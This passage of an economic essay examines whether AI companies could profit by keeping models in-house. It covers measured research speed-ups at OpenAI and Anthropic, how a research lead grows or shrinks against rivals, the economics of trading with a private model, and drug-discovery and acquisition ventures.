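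The company could also save on wages, but so far agents have added to its costs. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At 250 working days a year, that is $600,000 and $5.75 million annually. These are list prices, so the real cost was lower if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

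In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best agents. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, but both answers suggest that the gain is mostly extra research.

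### How much of the work agents can do

In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimating how often agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

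That last figure is a little surprising, since AlphaEvolve's savings came from much the same kind of low-level engineering. The difference may be that AlphaEvolve had an automatic test for every attempt. An engineer who asks for new serving code often can't specify in advance everything it must do.

These are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October. Researchers may simply have learned what to ask for. The rates also don't translate directly into time saved. Suppose a team has 100 three-hour tasks, or 300 hours of work. Agents attempt them all and complete 46. If people need half an hour to check each attempt, the team spends 50 hours on checking and 162 hours on the 54 failures, for a total of 212 hours. The work then goes about 1.4 times as fast. If each check takes an hour, it goes only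 about 1.1 times as fast. The example ignores anything useful that failed attempts leave behind.

Checking AI-written research can take a lot of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics results on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about "AI slop" and about agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

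In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and by October the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 workdays each day. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs supervision. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

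### How much faster the whole process runs

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

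METR's main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it tentatively put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%. If that is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9).

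Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. These figures are well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for their own output, as one would expect if AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others.

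### How a faster company extends its lead

Suppose AI makes 60% of research ten times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 46, with 40 days for the unchanged part and six for the rest, so research would run about 2.2 times as fast. More generally, if AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Even infinitely fast agents would raise the speed-up in this example only to 2.5, because the unchanged 40 days would remain. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster, the speed-up would be about 3.6. A company therefore gains more by giving agents new kinds of work than by making them faster at what they already do. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, weighted by how long the work would take people, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude made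 that 26% ten times faster and helped with nothing else, research and development as a whole would run about 1.3 times as fast.

At 2.2 times the old speed, six months of work yields about 13 months of ordinary progress. If a company starts with a six-month lead over rivals who get no speed-up, then after six months the rivals will have reached the company's starting point, and the company will be about 13 months ahead of them, more than double its original lead.

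If the rivals can buy the same model and get the same speed-up, they also make 13 months of progress. The gap is still six months of ordinary progress, but the rivals can now cover that distance in less than three months. Selling them the model therefore stops the lead from growing and cuts the time they need to catch up by more than half.

| Rivals' research speed | Gap after six months, in months of ordinary progress | Time rivals need to close it |
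|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 | 13 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 10 | 6.7 months |
| 2.2 times as fast | 6 | 2.8 months |

In this example the company's lead grows only if its rivals speed up by less than about 1.6 times. The strongest rivals could easily speed up by at least that much, because they have models of their own. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much an older model would help. If a rival's agents were seven months behind OpenAI's, they might complete 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, as OpenAI's did in March. In the example with half an hour of checking, the rival's team would speed up by only about 1.07 times, compared with 1.4 times for OpenAI's, so the rival would lose ground. But OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other than that, and anyone can download an open model that is about four months behind.

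Anthropic's recent history shows that a company can speed up and still lose ground when its rivals are improving too. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025. Yet Mowshowitz describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch for Anthropic in practical model quality relative to its rivals, with OpenAI's Astra making a strong impression.

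Rivals can also learn how a company sped up its research, even if they never use its model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. If the methods are that useful to others, keeping the model in-house protects only part of the lead, and staff who move to a competitor can take the methods with them.

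### Limits on the speed-up

Much of what AI doesn't speed up may be waiting for experiments to finish. Agents can write experiments faster than people can, but the experiments won't run any faster unless the agents also improve the code. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. It expects compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. The agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

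A company that stopped selling would have more compute for research, though the gain might be modest. Serving customers took about a fifth of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. Moving all of that to research would have increased research compute by about a quarter. If returns to compute are logarithmic, as Amodei thinks, that increase would give about a third of the benefit of doubling research compute.

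Buying more chips would add more compute than giving up customers would free, and for now there are more chips to buy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It says rising revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's supply has grown. A company that gave up its revenue would free some compute today but find it harder to buy more next year. As the leading companies take a larger share of the world's compute, chip production will limit all of them.

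Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose each month's worth of progress takes 5% more research than the one before. Six months at 2.2 times the old speed would then yield about ten months of progress instead of 13. This may slow rivals less, because a company that follows already knows that something works.

A better model could have the opposite effect. If the first six months of research produced a model that could do 80% of the work at ten times the speed, the next six months would yield about 21 months of ordinary progress. This compounding is why people expect one company to pull away from the rest. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within the next year, which makes an early stall less likely. Anthropic also thinks a stall is unlikely, but accepts that one could happen if research judgement doesn't improve with more data and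 compute, or if chips and electricity run short.

### A better model still has to earn something

The main objection to this route is that research alone only postpones the question of how to earn money. Once the company has a better model, it must choose again between selling it and using it for research. If six months of research was worth more than six months of sales last time, it may seem so again, and the company could go on like this for years without earning anything.

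People who argue for internal use also tend to overlook that a company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time. All the measured gains at OpenAI and Anthropic came while the companies had paying customers. OpenAI presents its researchers' use of agents as an example of what its customers can achieve. The benefit of withholding a model is therefore only what the company would lose by selling it, mainly some compute and some of its advantage over rivals, rather than the full speed-up.

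That effect may be modest. Suppose again that the company works 2.2 times as fast as before. Its rivals would work 1.5 times as fast if they could buy its model and 1.3 times as fast with only their own models. After six months, the company's lead is 6.7 months if it sells and 8.6 months if it doesn't. Forgoing six months of sales therefore adds about two months of lead, so it is worthwhile only if each extra month of lead is worth at least about three months of profit from customers. The company would do better to sell to everyone except its rivals, as long as they can't get the model through somebody else.

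The best reply is that a longer lead makes every later use more valuable, sometimes out of proportion to the added time. Suppose the company needs five months to turn the model into a product and launch it. A lead of 6.7 months then gives it 1.7 months without competitors, and a lead of 8.6 months gives it 3.6. If the product costs $1 billion to launch and earns $500 million a month until rivals catch up, the extra 1.9 months turn a loss of about $150 million into a profit of about $800 million.

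The reply works only if such a business exists and earns more than the company gave up. The $950 million difference in this example is far less than six months of Anthropic's current sales. The company would need to use the same lead in many businesses at once, or in one where a short lead is worth a great deal.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic may come closer than any other large AI company to staking its business on AI that does AI research. Mowshowitz takes this "closing the loop" to be the core plan in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage at which agents can build and train models themselves, and leaves the date open. On Mowshowitz's reading, then, the plan depends on an ability that Anthropic's models don't have yet.

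The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has to balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. This requirement gives the company some room to fund research that is slow to make money, but it doesn't show how the research would make money without customers.

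Mowshowitz also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry slows down. Fear of losing to rivals is a defensive reason to invest in research. If every leading company automates its research at about the same pace, none gains much of a lead, but any that stopped would fall behind. The research is then part of the cost of having a model that people will pay for, and the income still comes from selling that model.

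A company that relied on internal use alone would need another source of income before its money ran out. Trading is the obvious one to try first, because a trader can act on a better forecast the same day.

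## Trading financial markets with a private model

A company could make money from trading with a private model by forecasting prices better than other traders, or by trading on the knowledge that its next release will move prices. Better forecasts stay profitable only while other traders lack them, so the company has to keep the model to itself. Trading ahead of a release requires secrecy only until the announcement, after which the company wants as much publicity as it can get.

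Either way, the company needs a trading edge, which is the expected return, before trading costs, from a forecast that other traders don't have. If a share costs $100 and the company has good reason to expect an average price of $100.50 tomorrow, while everyone else expects $100, its edge is 0.5%.

### Trading ahead of the company's own release

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) argued that his colleagues had overlooked the income inventors could earn by trading on early knowledge of their inventions. Most thought that inventors earn too little because others copy them. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years trying to stop copying, largely without success. But he also knew before anyone else that cotton would become much cheaper to process. He could have traded on what that meant for the price of cotton, land that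 could grow it, warehouses and shipping firms, and the competing wool industry.

Hirshleifer illustrates the gain with an imaginary market in corn. A claim to one unit of corn next year, payable only if the harvest is good, costs 0.3 units today. Someone who learns privately that the harvest will be good can spend a fortune of 200 units on about 667 claims. When the news comes out, the price of a claim rises to 0.5 and the fortune grows to 333 units. The trader therefore has an incentive to publicise the news once the purchases are complete.

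In early 2026, several announcements by Anthropic moved share prices enough to make such a trade look attractive. CNN (2026) reports that plugins for Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, set off a fall in legal and financial software shares. Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for weaknesses in software, also set off a fall in cybersecurity shares, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* and Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). After Anthropic then said that its coding tool could modernise code written in COBOL, an old programming language common on IBM's mainframes, IBM's shares had their worst day since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026).

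| Announcement | Day of the fall | Falls in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork plugins, 30 January | 3 February | LegalZoom 19.7%, Thomson Reuters 15.8%, RELX 14%, FactSet 10.5% |
| Claude Code Security, 20 February | 20 February | JFrog nearly 25%, Okta more than 9%, CrowdStrike nearly 8% |
| COBOL, 23 February | 23 February | IBM 13.2% |

US law generally lets a company trade other firms' shares on knowledge of its own plans, because insider trading requires a breach of duty or confidence, and the plans belong to the company. It may not trade on secrets that a customer or partner entrusted to it, and it would commit fraud if it made a misleading announcement to move prices.

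Investors' reactions are harder to predict than the table suggests. Barclays said the fall in cybersecurity shares "seems incongruent", because its analyst didn't see the new tool as competing with any company the bank covered. The delay before shares fell also varied. Traders began selling cybersecurity shares within minutes of the announcement, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026), but legal software shares collapsed on a Tuesday, after the plugins had been public since the previous Friday. Anyone who foresaw that reaction on Monday could have made the trade without working at Anthropic.

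*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds a more regular pattern in the days around 29 releases of leading models, when shares that usually move with AI did better than shares that don't. A company could bet on the difference between the two groups without having to guess which software firm investors will worry about next.

Hirshleifer was cautious about how much an inventor could earn. The inventor may have little money to trade with, and investors may not believe an offer to share the secret. Other events can also move the same prices, so Whitney couldn't be sure that cotton would get cheaper after he invented the gin. A more useful invention doesn't necessarily move prices more, either. Hirshleifer mentions that a small improvement in locomotives could send a railway along a different route and transform land values along both routes.

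A more basic problem with this case for internal use alone is that an AI company could trade ahead of a release and then sell the product too. Hirshleifer notes that speculation gives an inventor an extra source of gain, with or without a patent. The company might have to sell the product for the trade to work, since investors sold shares in LegalZoom and Thomson Reuters because they expected customers to use Anthropic's tools instead. A company known for never selling anything would probably worry investors less. The companies whose shares fell are also natural customers for AI, and they might not keep buying from a supplier that bets against them.

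### How much trading firms earn

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* bases its case on better forecasting, which could earn money every day. The essay says some trading firms make as much as $50 billion a year in net trading revenue, which is trading gains after losses but before wages and most other expenses. It puts the industry's total at about $200 billion.

The industry's revenue depends on which firms are counted. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich that specialist trading firms made $114 billion in revenue in 2025 and banks' trading businesses made $260.7 billion. The $200 billion figure is therefore too high for the specialists alone and well below the combined total of about $375 billion. An AI company couldn't easily compete for most of the banks' share, which increasingly comes from arranging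 complicated trades for large clients.

Jane Street, the most successful specialist trading firm, earned $39.6 billion in 2025, more than any Wall Street bank. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the firm had earned more than $40 billion for the year by mid-August 2026, despite losing about $15 billion in July. It may therefore reach $50 billion this year, but no other specialist earns nearly as much. Hudson River Trading earned about $12.3 billion in 2025 (Hedgeweek, 2026). Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) gives $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities, of which about $6.5 billion was earnings before interest, taxes and similar items.

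Only part of this revenue comes from forecasting. Of the specialists' $114 billion, $30.2 billion came from market making, where a firm continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the small gap between its two prices. Market makers must react within milliseconds, which is too fast for a large language model. The other $84.3 billion came from trading and investing the firms' own money, and it includes gains on stakes in private companies. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that such gains lifted Jane Street's 2025 result, and Doherty and colleagues name Anthropic as one of its early investments. Some of the revenue that the essay urges AI companies to pursue therefore comes from increases in the value of AI companies.

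To replace Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, a trading business would almost immediately have to earn money at about four-fifths of Jane Street's record 2025 pace.

### Why a bigger order earns less per dollar

Market impact is the move in price against a trader that the trader's own orders cause. A buyer takes the cheapest shares on offer first and then has to pay more for the next ones. Other traders see the buying and raise their prices. A common approximation is the square-root rule:

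cost per dollar traded = Y × volatility × √(order / daily volume)

Volatility is the typical size of a day's price move, daily volume is the value of shares traded in a day, and Y is a constant that traders estimate from data. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses the rule with Y equal to 1 to charge simulated traders for their orders. For a share with 2% volatility, buying 1% of the daily volume then costs 0.2% of the order's value. Buying 4% costs 0.4%, so an order four times as large costs eight times as many dollars.

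The most profitable order follows from this. Call the edge e, the order Q, the volatility σ and the daily volume V. The trader's profit is

profit = Q × (e − Yσ√(Q/V))

One more dollar in the order brings in e. It also makes every other dollar of the order slightly more expensive, so its full cost is one and a half times the average cost per dollar. The trader should stop when that full cost equals e, at which point the average cost is two-thirds of the edge and the trader keeps the remaining third:

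best order = V × (2e / 3Yσ)²

best profit = (e / 3) × best order = 4Ve³ / (27Y²σ²)

The most profitable order size grows with the square of the edge, and the profit per dollar traded grows in proportion to the edge, so total profit grows with its cube. With Y equal to 1, volatility of 2% and daily volume of $1 billion, an edge of 0.5% gives a most profitable order of about $27.8 million and a profit of about $46,000. The last column of the table assumes the company can place the most profitable order in 1,000 such stocks on each of 250 trading days.

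| Edge | Best order per share | Profit per share per day | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $6.9 million | $5,800 | $1.4 billion |
| 0.5% | $27.8 million | $46,000 | $11.6 billion |
| 1% | $111 million | $370,000 | $93 billion |

This cubic relationship is the best argument for trading with a model that is far ahead. A company whose forecasts are twice as good as another trader's could earn eight times as much from the same market. By the same rule, a small advantage earns disproportionately little, and a company that loses a tenth of its edge loses 27% of its profit.

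Trading would also use very little compute. If the company spent $1,000 a day running its model on each of the 1,000 shares, it would spend $250 million a year, compared with a profit of $11.6 billion in the middle row. The company might have to take chips away from customers to do research, but it wouldn't have to do so to trade. Its only reason to stop selling access to the model would be to keep the forecasts exclusive.

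### What the calculation leaves out

The $11.6 billion is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. To get an edge of 0.5% on a share that moves up or down by 2% a day, the trader has to predict the direction correctly 62.5% of the time. Doing that every day, on 1,000 shares that other professionals also study, would be remarkable. At an edge of 1%, the calculation gives $93 billion, more than all the specialist firms earned from trading and investing their own money in 2025.

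Few stocks trade $1 billion a day. Profit rises in proportion to volume, so if the average stock traded $100 million a day, the company would make about $1.2 billion. The calculation also includes the cost of buying shares but not of selling them again. If selling costs as much as buying, Y is in effect 2 instead of 1, and the profit at $1 billion of daily volume falls to a quarter, or $2.9 billion.

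Another omission is the correlation between bets. A model that misjudges interest rates will misjudge hundreds of shares on the same day. If the 1,000 bets were independent, the company would make $46 million on an average day, its result would typically differ from that by about $18 million, and it would lose money about one day a year. If each pair of bets had a correlation of just 0.1, the average would stay the same, but the typical difference would be $176 million and the company would lose money on about 40% of days. It would hold about $28 billion of positions throughout, partly with borrowed money unless it had that much to spare.

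Counterparties also learn. A trading firm that keeps selling to the same buyer just before prices rise will start to charge that buyer more or copy its purchases. The square-root rule omits this learning because it treats each order as independent of earlier ones. If the learning halved the AI firm's edge, seven-eighths of the profit would disappear.

The rule also gives a rough value for trading ahead of a release. Suppose an AI company expects a launch to hurt 20 software companies, each with $300 million in daily share trading and 2% daily volatility. Over two weeks, it sells short one day's volume of each stock, borrowing and selling $6 billion of shares to buy back later. It loses about 2% to market impact when it sells and another 2% when it buys back. If the stocks fall by 10% on average, it makes $360 million. If only half the stocks fall, the average drop is 5% and the profit is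 $60 million.

Even the larger sum is modest for a leading AI company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made more than that every five days after subtracting the cost of computing for customers. The trade would also get harder to repeat, because after two or three launches other traders would take heavy short selling of software shares as a sign that a new model was coming.

### When other traders have the same forecast

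Other traders with the same model would reduce the company's profit from forecasting. Suppose the AI company in the middle row sells its model to a trading firm, which makes the same forecasts. Both buy the same shares at the same time, and each pays for the price move that their combined orders cause. If each places the most profitable order given the other's order, they buy more in total than one trader would, and costs use up four-fifths of the edge instead of two-thirds.

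| Traders with the forecast | Total profit per share per day | Profit for each | Profit for each under the essay's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $46,300 | $46,300 | $46,300 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $11,600 |
| 4 | $27,400 | $6,900 | $2,900 |
| 10 | $13,500 | $1,350 | $460 |

The last column applies the essay's inverse-proportion rule, which roughly matches the square-root rule only when many firms share the forecast. With two firms, the total falls by 14%, much less than the 50% that the essay's rule implies.

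Sharing the forecast still costs the AI company money. Even if it could collect one trading firm's whole profit as a fee, it would end up with $40,000 per share per day instead of $46,300. With nine trading firms as customers, it would lose about 70%.

An AI firm that trades with its private model has a reason to refuse access to trading firms, but not to other customers unless they would pass the access on. Trading firms could still use a rival's model, so the AI firm's advantage depends on how much better its private model forecasts than the best model they can get. That difference may be small if the lead is only a few months.

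### Whether language models can find an edge

Published tests have found little sign of a trading edge, though none has used a laboratory's best private model. In the most careful test, Wang had six small and mid-size models trade 56 large US shares in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Each model got market data and recent headlines, and decided once every five trading days what to buy or sell.

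Across 91 runs, no model earned statistically significant alpha, the return from choosing shares beyond what anyone could earn by holding the market or a common style of share. In the median run, market and style accounted for 78% of the return. The models' individual decisions did about as well as choosing a random share in the same industry on the same day. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any of the models.

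Wang's results on news are especially relevant to the essay's claim that an AI company's traders could dominate in trading on press releases and earnings reports. The models favoured shares with good news, but the news had almost no relationship with returns over the next five days. Two of the models earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. In the 2026 data, headlines had no measurable further effect on price an hour after publication.

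A small timing error can make a losing trading rule look profitable. One simple rule bought shares after good earnings news and sold short after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so those trades relied on news that had not yet been published. When Wang matched headlines to prices by the minute and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

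A model's memory of past prices causes a similar problem. Wang asked one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time because it had read about 2022 in training. A company that tests its newest model on past prices may therefore be measuring what the model remembers. It can trust only tests on the months since the training data ended, and its lead may last only a few months. If a strategy's average yearly profit is twice the typical yearly swing in that profit, the company needs about a year of live trading to distinguish it clearly from luck. A company with a four-month lead would need a considerably better strategy to learn that it worked before the lead ended.

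Wang's result doesn't rule out an edge for a much better model. The simulated traders could hold only ten shares at once, could not sell short, and made decisions only once a week. None of the models was the strongest available in late 2026. A larger model that read every company filing in full and ran its own statistical tests would be performing a different task from the simulated traders.

Live contests avoid both the timing and the memory problem, because the outcomes are not yet known. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave models live prices and news and had them trade US shares and bet on Polymarket, a site where people wager on events. The trial lasted only 50 days, and Wang points out that nobody can rerun those days with a newer model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes from a similar contest that AI agents can trade profitably in real time, but one of its agents lost 38.7% on Tesla shares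 with one model and gained 21.9% with another. When results vary that much over a short period, some agents would make a profit by luck.

In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), the hedge fund Bridgewater tested the narrower question of whether models can tell which documents matter to an investor. Given simple instructions, leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 50% accuracy on six sorting tasks. Detailed instructions from the fund's experts raised the best model to 78.2%. Bridgewater then trained an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on examples its investors had labelled. That model reached 84.7%, and each task cost 13.8 times less to run.

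The study measures document sorting rather than returns, and it appeared on the website of Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service Bridgewater used. It still weakens the case that an AI company could beat trading firms with a better general model. On these tasks, investors' unwritten judgement improved an open model by more than the gap between it and the best closed ones, and that judgement belongs to the fund. Bridgewater also found that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more to use than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. An AI company could hire experienced investors to label examples for its own model, and many of its staff already come from trading firms, according to the essay, but the labelling would take time and the company's lead would shrink in the meantime.

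### The losses at Situational Awareness

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on the growth of AI, shows how a trader with a strong view can lose badly even if the view turns out to be right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2024. It returned 439% in the first half of 2026 and reached $45 billion in assets with eight employees, according to The Decoder. In July, AI shares fell and the fund lost 67%, according to its letter to investors (Sen and Saini, 2026). It was still up 80% for the year.

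The fund's borrowing turned a bad month into a crisis. When a fund holds $2 of shares for every $1 of its investors' money, they lose two-thirds of that money if the shares fall by a third. As prices fell, the fund's lenders demanded more cash, and it had to sell when there were few buyers. It sold most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. By November it managed about $10 billion, mostly in private companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

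Publicity made the losses worse. Aschenbrenner told investors that other traders had moved against shares publicly associated with the fund, and compared the result to a bank run. An AI company that traded on a large scale would also have trouble hiding its positions. Its brokers and lenders would know many of them, and US regulators require large investment managers to publish certain holdings every quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading, though such an inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing.

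The fund's bets rested on Aschenbrenner's expectations about AI and the infrastructure it needs, so the fund isn't a test of trading with a private model. But an AI company would be tempted to make the same bets, since AI is what it knows best. If investors lost faith in AI, the company would lose money on its trades at the same time as it became harder to raise more. To avoid this, it would have to trade in assets that have little to do with AI, where knowing its own plans would not help.

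The July losses also don't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about AI. The fund had resumed buying AI shares by the end of September. Its largest disclosed new holding, SharonAI, fell 58% in October, though it is not known whether the fund still owned the shares then. The fund has since discussed borrowing again and raising more capital, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. It also has a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion, so a good part of its remaining value depends on the success of a company that sells access to its models.

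### AI developers that have tried trading

The best-documented attempt by a leading AI laboratory is Google DeepMind's. People familiar with the work have told reporters that DeepMind had a project to apply AI to financial trading and held exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, did not make the project a priority, which surprised some staff, and it eventually disbanded. This suggests that an AI laboratory can see an opportunity in trading and still prefer to put its researchers on something else, though it doesn't show that the trading would have failed.

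Three former DeepMind researchers who had built a poker-playing AI went into trading. Lara Translate's *The DeepMind trio who built a poker AI are now making money* cites the chief executive of their company, EquiLibre, as saying that it has not had a losing month since 2025. This is weak evidence because a count of winning months doesn't show how much the company earned or risked. EquiLibre also built its system for trading, so its record is little evidence of what a general model could earn.

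The essay's remark that Safe Superintelligence trades with its own model is a rumour with no named source, though the idea is plausible for a laboratory that has no product to sell. The secretive hedge fund Renaissance Technologies shows that a private trading edge can be profitable for decades, but it had no large business selling its methods to give up. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to stop selling access to their models to keep them private, unless they traded while continuing to sell.

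## Building or buying businesses that run on the model

A trading forecast stops earning money soon after other traders can make it too. A business can earn for much longer, because rivals who match the model still lack the business's patents, licences and customers. But the AI company has to get those first, and some take years.

The company can start a subsidiary, buy an existing firm and automate it, or supply its model and engineers to a partner in return for shares or royalties.

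### Starting a subsidiary

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs inside Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021. Isomorphic's private system estimates how tightly a possible drug will bind to a protein, which helps chemists choose which molecules to make, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). In February 2026, Isomorphic reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, a model from 2024, on a difficult test of predicting how drugs and proteins fit together.

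The system designs molecules, but Isomorphic still has to hire biologists and chemists, pay for laboratory tests, and run trials on patients. It has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, including $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November. Those two rounds were the largest investments in any biotechnology company in 2026 (Jensen, 2026, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*).

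Five years after its founding, Isomorphic still has no drug in human trials. When it announced the November round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results from preclinical work, meaning work done before tests on people. The company had planned to start trials by the end of 2025 and now plans to do so by the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

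Isomorphic shows that investors will fund a subsidiary with a private model for years before it has a product. It is weaker evidence on whether an AI company could support itself through such subsidiaries, because Alphabet gives up little by keeping a drug-design system private. Few customers outside the drug industry would want one, and Alphabet still sells its general Gemini models.

### Buying a company

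Buying a company brings in people, contracts and data at once. Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a New York start-up working in secret, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. TechInformed reports that sources close to the deal confirmed it had closed but would not discuss the price. The purchase mainly brought in expertise. Co-founder Nathan Frey had led a group at the drug company Genentech that worked on AI models for designing molecules.

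Anthropic's second known purchase in the field was much smaller. In July 2026 it bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) describes how he used Claude to organise contracts, track projects and handle data from 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months, Mithril took a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy from an idea to a first test in mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the test, as did one in the highest-dose group.

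Those results are promising, but the test was tiny. Mithril also needed much that Claude couldn't supply, including money from the investment firm Atlas Venture, part-time scientific advisers and the laboratories. Anthropic has since built its own laboratory for physical experiments, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

Mithril also complicates the argument for withholding a model. Tranbarger did this work as a Claude customer, before Anthropic owned the company. His success suggests that a customer with a good idea can use a model better than its maker would have, and that the maker can buy the customer's business afterwards.

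These programmes may not be meant to earn much. The Decoder reports that Anthropic plans to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, partly to learn how to build better tools for the industry. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) presents drug discovery as part of Anthropic's answer to investors who want growth and profits, but that growth could just as well come from selling Claude to drug companies.

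### Taking shares or royalties

In December 2025 OpenAI partnered with and took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT-support firms and redesigns how they work. OpenAI (2025) said it would place research, product and engineering teams inside those firms, starting with repetitive, rule-based work. OpenAI paid no cash for the stake and may receive part of Thrive's future returns, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings deepens ties*, which cites the Financial Times. Thrive's parent company is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

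By August 2026 Thrive Holdings owned more than 70 businesses and had raised over $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its accounting arm had used AI agents on more than 7,000 tax returns and cut preparation time by over 30%. Its IT arm, Shield, claimed to resolve help-desk requests 36 times as fast. Dina (2026), in *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*, warns that all these figures come from Thrive, that nobody has audited them, and that Thrive hasn't published the baselines for comparison.

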